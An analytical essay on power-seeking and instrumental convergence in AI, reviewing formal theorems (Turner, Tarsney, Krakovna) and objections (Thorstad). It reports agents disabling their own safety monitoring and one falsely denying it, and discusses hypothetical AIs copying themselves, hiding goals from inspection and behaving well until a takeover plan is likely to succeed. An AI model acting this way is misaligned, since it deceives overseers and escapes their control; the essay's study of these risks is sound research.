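Behaviour in realistic tasks is more informative. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces where breaking a rule would help them finish the job, and they rarely broke it. They did so more often when the shortcut was more useful or indispensable, and this had a larger effect than raising the stakes. An agent that treats a shortcut as a means should respond this way, whereas one that liked breaking rules for its own sake should break them even when it gained nothing.

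Some values from training seem to resist instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but were reluctant to abandon security or privacy. Arike and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in an experiment without a first phase. With a weak system prompt, pressure moved agents from profit to low emissions (scores of 0.51 to 0.93) more than from low emissions to profit (0.25 to 0.37), although differences between the messages may explain this. If models already lean towards low emissions, the two studies differ in more than the age of their models, because that lean would help Arike and colleagues' agents return to their end and make it harder for Menon and colleagues' agents to give up their means.

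A model may protect a value because it expects the value to be useful later or because it cares about the value itself. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still reacted to threats in the final round of a game, when reacting could no longer bring any future reward. This counts against the idea that the model was only calculating its later winnings. But the model could also have been following a rule instilled by training, without considering whether the game was about to end.

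### Agents at work

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents doing coding work had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC Audio, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it could not yet explain the behavior satisfactorily. The logs would look the same whether an agent did this because it treated monitoring as an obstacle to its task, because it had misread an instruction, or because training had left it with a tendency to avoid monitoring.

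In an incident like this, the agent acts before the task is finished, so the action may still help it finish. Nobody has tested whether the behaviour continues when the action no longer has that use. The agent's own explanation is not much help, since one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied what it had done. Investigators would need to rerun the job many times, with monitoring that clearly did not interfere with the task and instructions that clearly protected the monitoring. If the agent then left the monitoring alone, it had probably been switching it off as a means to finish the task or because of a misunderstanding. If it kept switching the monitoring off, they would still need to clear its context and run the job again to check whether it was copying something there.

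## Does the difference make power-seeking AI less worrying or more?

Investigators might be relieved to learn that an agent had switched off its monitoring only to finish a task, because such an agent would leave the monitoring alone once it no longer got in the way. They might also worry more, because many other tasks would give an agent the same reason to switch it off. There is a similar disagreement about power-seeking AI in general. The best-known arguments that advanced AI will seek power assume something close to an ideal agent, and sceptics reply that real systems are not ideal. But a trained system may hold on to power after it stops being useful, which an ideal agent would not do.

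### Counting the goals that favour power

An optimal policy always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, so it behaves like an ideal maximizer of that reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments most reward functions give such a policy a reason to seek power. They defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

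As before, γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the state's value under the best policy and R(s) is its reward. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence it, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After a shutdown, an agent stays in one state forever and can expect an average of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, and one with nine states to choose from can expect 9/10.

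The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, he meets a ghost and dies. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so surviving is optimal twice as often as dying. Survival is purely a means here, because none of the six assignments gives any utility to survival itself.

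Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

A sceptic can say that the theorems describe an agent nobody will ever build. Alex Turner, the first author, now largely agrees. He once defended studying optimal policies against a critic who called it a misguided way to predict what trained agents do, but he later wrote that the critic was right. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using an internal utility function, whatever rewards shaped them.

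### Agents that are far from optimal

Turner and Tadepalli had already tried to drop the assumption of optimality. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings can be a reward function or just a single number. In one example, the procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival. Their main theorem generalizes this. If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n counterparts that lead to the larger set, and no two settings share a counterpart, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set.

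Turner and Tadepalli apply this to the game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose a training algorithm explores well enough to find its way around the first room, which contains a key, and three others, one of which contains a sword. The designer gives each item a different positive reward. If the key earns more, the agent can stay in the first room. If the designer swaps the rewards, the agent leaves to get the sword. An older algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards can't redirect it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, in which case the tendency to seek power would grow with capability.

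This answers the objection about optimality, but it uses a weak notion of seeking power. An agent that picks its final outcome at random also counts as tending to seek power, because most outcomes require it to survive. Such an agent would avoid the ghost two times in three without any special effort. The theorem therefore supports the claim that few goals favour being shut down, but gives much less support to the claim that trained agents will work hard to prevent shutdown.

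Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training and assume the agent has learned one of them. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. As a rough illustration, suppose training has settled nothing about how the agent ranks shutdown and nine other outcomes it can reach. If every ranking is equally likely, shutdown comes first only one time in ten.

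The assumption that the agent has learned a goal is a strong one. Some of the small networks in the maze experiments may have learned only what to walk towards. Developers also don't choose rewards at random, so where shutdown ranks need not be random either.

### Why Thorstad would not rob a bank

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that proving power is useful would be far from enough to predict a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks the usual arguments establish only that power would be useful.

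This objection is about ends, and it applies equally to ideal agents. An ideal maximizer that gave enough weight to fairness would also leave the bank alone. For Thorstad, the danger depends on what else the agent cares about, and slightly wrong ends are not enough to create it. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow anyone.

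He also doubts that counting reward functions can tell us what a particular agent will do. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most ways of reshuffling his values would make him prefer some crime. But his upbringing did not shuffle his values, so this doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. Likewise, most of the reward functions in the count may never have been likely outcomes for an agent with even a moderate ability to learn human values.

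His most ingenious objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The agent can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, which might mean that developers could keep AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. It is more plausible that a sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another and treat the whole network like a single shutdown state. If so, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

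A defender of the theorems could count only differences that matter to goals an AI might plausibly have. That seems sensible, but it requires information about the AI's goals, and much of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed to require little such information.

### Knowing that a key is useless

Thorstad also thinks that broad training protects language models from hoarding means. He argues that a simple agent may learn to collect keys for their own sake, but a model trained on text about nearly everything can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. When he put the idea to GPT-4o, it replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because only opened chests earned points. He also asked it about a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI seeking a quick cure for cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o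 refused and gave the right moral reasons.

These answers show what the model knows, but an agent can know that a means is useless and still pursue it. In some runs, GPT-OSS-20B fetched a useless key even though it had been told what keys were for. In the hedge-fund simulations, some models correctly named their new goal but did not fully pursue it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly notes that sociopaths can be aware of moral rules without always acting on them.

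This reply shows that explanations are not enough, but the failures it relies on are small, such as spending a few extra moves to fetch a useless key. Thorstad can fairly say that no known case comes close to the degree of misgeneralization a catastrophe would require. Knowledge also helps an agent that stops to use it, and prompting a language model to reconsider is much easier than persuading a miser to do so.

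### When power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He imagines an expected-utility maximizer, with randomly generated utilities, choosing between two positions that each let it bring about certain probability distributions over outcomes. If one position allows everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra possibilities extend in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might allow, the agent is practically certain to choose that position and would even take some risk to reach it.

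But most real choices involve trade-offs, and then there may be no answer to which position has more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, given here with ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves the others with 1/12 each.

An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest a utility of 1 prefers the first position, which is worth 1 to it because it can rule out the bad outcome there. The second is worth 11/12. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0 prefers the second position, which is worth 1/4 to it, compared with 1/9 for the first. We can't predict which position an agent will choose unless we know something about its ends.

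This difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than that, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive if AI agents have a good chance of gaining such power, and less predictive in a world like today's, with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet private life.

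If Tarsney is right, the everyday behaviour of an agent that wants power only as a means is a poor guide to what it will do when the stakes are highest. It might decline many small opportunities to gain power because none was worth the trouble, then take the one that offered control of everything. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would be more likely to reveal this in small choices.

Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. One friend's power limits another's when they want different things and won't give way. He also points out that an agent might dislike seeking power, though if we don't know its ends, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it.

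### How training could make power an end

The agents in the arguments so far want power only as a means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that this may change, in a section it calls its most speculative. People are not born wanting money, but the paper cites experiments in which receiving money activated the brain's reward system much as pleasant tastes and smells do. Like Mill, it explains this by association. Similarly, if an AI repeatedly received reward when it gained power, power might become one of its ends. It might then seek power in general, not only the kinds that helped with its tasks.

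The brain experiments are limited evidence, because a brain that had only learned to predict reward from money should respond to money too. The results are therefore consistent with a stored value that would fade if money stopped buying anything. For means to become ends, an AI would also have to keep learning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* predicts that future systems will keep adapting because that would make them more useful, and developers already update their models through further training.

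In 2024 Alex Turner set out a more detailed argument in six steps:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision.
2. Doing so will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and that behaviour will generalize.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions over and over.
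6. There is a decent chance that the circuits this strengthens will favour gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

He thinks this could start with something trivial, such as an AI reserving a little more computing time than it needs, just in case. In a dangerous version, the AI copies itself to another group of computers, explaining that its present ones are unreliable and that it wants to serve the user better. It might care about the user and believe its own explanation, with no secret plan.

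The argument depends mostly on its last step. An AI that seeks power to finish a task may take exactly the same actions as one that seeks power for its own sake, so rewarding those actions could strengthen either motive. Only tasks where extra power is useless or harmful can distinguish the two motives, and such tasks are harder to devise for money or access than for keys in a maze. Turner suggests that training should also take account of what happens inside the network, since the motives might look different there even if the actions don't.

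Gwern replied that he could not see what this added to ordinary instrumental convergence. Any useful agent has to deal with unreliable hardware, strange requests and rising prices, so keeping something in reserve, without being able to say exactly what for, is like buying insurance. He thought it hardly matters if some part of the network "wants" power in order to produce this behaviour, because at some level an agent has to stop deliberating and act. A muscle "wants", in a loose sense, to contract when a nerve signals it to, but the contraction still serves a further purpose.

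According to another commenter, Turner replied that he had meant a desire of the whole agent, not of its parts. He had in mind a tendency simply to seek power, rather than to carry out a broader plan that calls for it.

Gwern is right that spare computing time is often worth having. Suppose a spare hour costs $1, the job has a 10% chance of overrunning, and an overrun without a spare hour costs $20. The hour saves $2 on average, so a prudent agent buys it. Once the job is finished and no other work is coming, the hour is worth nothing, so a prudent agent that knows this stops buying. If Turner is right, some agents will keep buying. Turner's own predictions distinguish the two views less clearly. He expected AI agents to be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and to seek power in unfamiliar settings without any larger plan. Gwern thought both were already true and that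 any flexible agent would behave this way.

### The same job, two kinds of agent

Suppose two AI agents rent servers to run simulations for a company. One is close to an ideal expected-utility maximizer, and its only goal is to finish the simulations. The other is a bounded agent that was often rewarded in training after renting more servers.

The ideal agent may not return all its servers when the company's last simulation is done. If it has no better use for them, it may keep some to check the results again, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. And if its end is something like raising profits, there is no last simulation. The bounded agent may keep renting servers because the end of the work looks much like a pause between jobs, or it may stop because it rented in response to new requests and no more are coming. Finishing the work therefore limits the ideal agent less reliably than we might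 hope, and its effect on the bounded agent is hard to predict.

The ideal agent is less worrying than the bounded one when extra power stops being useful. If a software licence allows the company to use only fifty servers, the ideal agent has no reason to rent a fifty-first unless it has another use for it. The bounded agent may still rent sixty. Reminding it of the limit should correct this if it is relying on an old estimate of what servers are worth, but not if it has come to want servers for their own sake.

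Suppose someone tells both agents that renting more servers is delaying treatment at a nearby hospital. The ideal agent takes this into account at once, but the delay itself gives it a reason to stop only if the patients matter to its ends. If they don't, but it learns that the company would shut it down for causing a delay, it has a reason either to stop or to hide what it is doing. The bounded agent might agree that the patients matter and still rent the next server. The ideal agent always takes correct information into account, but this has a good effect only if its ends are good.

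The ideal agent is far more dangerous than a bounded one when success requires a long plan. Suppose gaining control of a data centre takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the plan. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of success. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. An unreliable agent could make up for this by trying many times, but each failure would give people a chance to notice and respond. A better planner could also behave well until it was confident of success.

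*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, compares two kinds of AI that differ in much the same way. A schemer does well in training as a means to some long-term goal, whereas a fitness-seeker wants success in training, or something close to it, for its own sake. The paper judges that fitness-seekers are more likely than schemers and easier to defend against. But it warns that fitness-seekers would pose an enormous risk if they became far more capable than people, though schemers would be worse.

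For now, this makes a bounded agent that keeps pursuing a useless means look less worrying than an ideal agent that pursues a useful one. Renting sixty servers instead of fifty is wasteful, but the waste shows up on the bill. This reassurance holds only while the bounded agent plans poorly.

### A better optimizer with an inherited end

An AI might come to value power as an end while it is still a poor optimizer, and then become a much better one. It would no longer make the mistakes that had exposed it, and unlike an agent that wants power only as a means, it would keep seeking power even when more power had no further use.

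During training, a planner can lose the link between a means and its purpose. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer needs some extra reasoning to check whether doing well in training still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes, the check serves no use in training and may gradually disappear, leaving the AI to pursue success in training as an end. The same could happen with power. An agent that always found servers useful might lose the reasoning about what they were for. This is a hypothesis, and a network might keep the check if it used the same reasoning for other tasks.

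Once the agent values a means as an end, better optimization gives it no reason to stop. Suppose it values each finished simulation at 1 and each server it controls at 0.1. If it pursues both ends, it will finish 500 simulations and control 1,000 servers, for a total utility of 600. If it made itself stop valuing servers, it would finish 550 simulations but control only 100 servers. That outcome is worth 560 by its current utilities, so it keeps both ends. This is why Bostrom counts keeping one's final goals among the convergent means.

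Further training might still weaken the AI's liking for servers, as it would if renting too many reduced its reward. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an AI that understood its situation would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize misbehaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the goals behind that behaviour. This requires the AI to know a good deal about its training and to care about what happens afterwards. A less capable agent might lose its attraction to power long before it was able to protect that attraction from training.

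Inspection can also give an agent a reason to delete its liking for servers. Suppose developers have a 10% chance of detecting the liking, and would then shut the agent down, leaving it with a utility of 0. Keeping the liking now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 600 = 540, which is less than the 560 the agent would get by deleting it. An ideal agent that could alter itself would therefore delete the liking. In this example, any chance of detection above about 7% is enough. But inspection would also give an agent a reason to hide the liking, so it helps only if hiding is difficult.

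Thorstad's bank example applies here too, since someone can want money for its own sake and still not rob anyone. How far a power-seeking agent would go depends on how its ends add up. Suppose it assigns a utility of −1,000 to disempowering humanity and 0.001 to each server it controls. Gaining a million extra servers would offset the harm, and gaining any more would make it worthwhile to the agent. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping". If the total value the agent placed on servers levelled off at 10, it would never accept the trade. People who argue that power can become an end rarely say which pattern they expect. Mill's misers, whose desire for money keeps growing, resemble the first, but many people enjoy having some control and are satisfied with a modest amount.

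### Could reflection remove it?

A more capable agent might notice that its interest in power began as a means and give it up, depending on what that interest is. If it is an outdated estimate of how useful power is, thinking further ahead should correct it, so becoming a better optimizer would solve the problem. Some of the attraction to power that training produces may well be of this kind.

If power has become an end for an agent, learning where that end came from does not by itself give the agent a reason to drop it. A woman who discovers that she loves the sea only because her family took its holidays there will probably go on loving it. If she discovers that her fear of dogs comes from a single bite, she may try to overcome it, but because it spoils her walks. Ends usually give way when they conflict with other ends. Power does so less often than most, because it also helps the agent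 achieve its other ends. Gaining more power would conflict with them if it hurt people the agent cares about.

Real AI systems may not start out with a clear list of ends. Redwood Research describes a motivation as a pattern inside an AI that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result, and adds that an AI can have motivations without a coherent long-term goal. An AI like this would have to settle what it wanted as it became more consistent. It might decide that power was only useful for other things. But it might also make the helper's mistake from the key example, reading its ends off its stored values and so turning an estimate of power's value into an end.

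Thorstad's evidence offers some hope. Language models have learned a great deal about misers, tyrants and means pursued after they stop serving their purpose, so they are well placed to recognize the pattern in themselves. When GPT-4o was asked about its goal in one of the hedge-fund runs, it recommended selling shares that it should already have sold. An AI that mainly wanted to do what its developers intended would also have a reason to report a leftover attraction to power and ask them to remove it.

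Turner's example of the AI that copies itself suggests a reason to worry more. The AI explains that copying itself will let it serve the user better, but this explanation comes from the same network as the urge to make the copy. If training has strengthened that urge, it may also have biased the AI's judgment about whether the copy is necessary, and another instance of the model asked to check its reasoning could share the bias. Reflection is therefore more likely to help early, while the AI's other ends still outweigh its interest in power and its developers can still change it.
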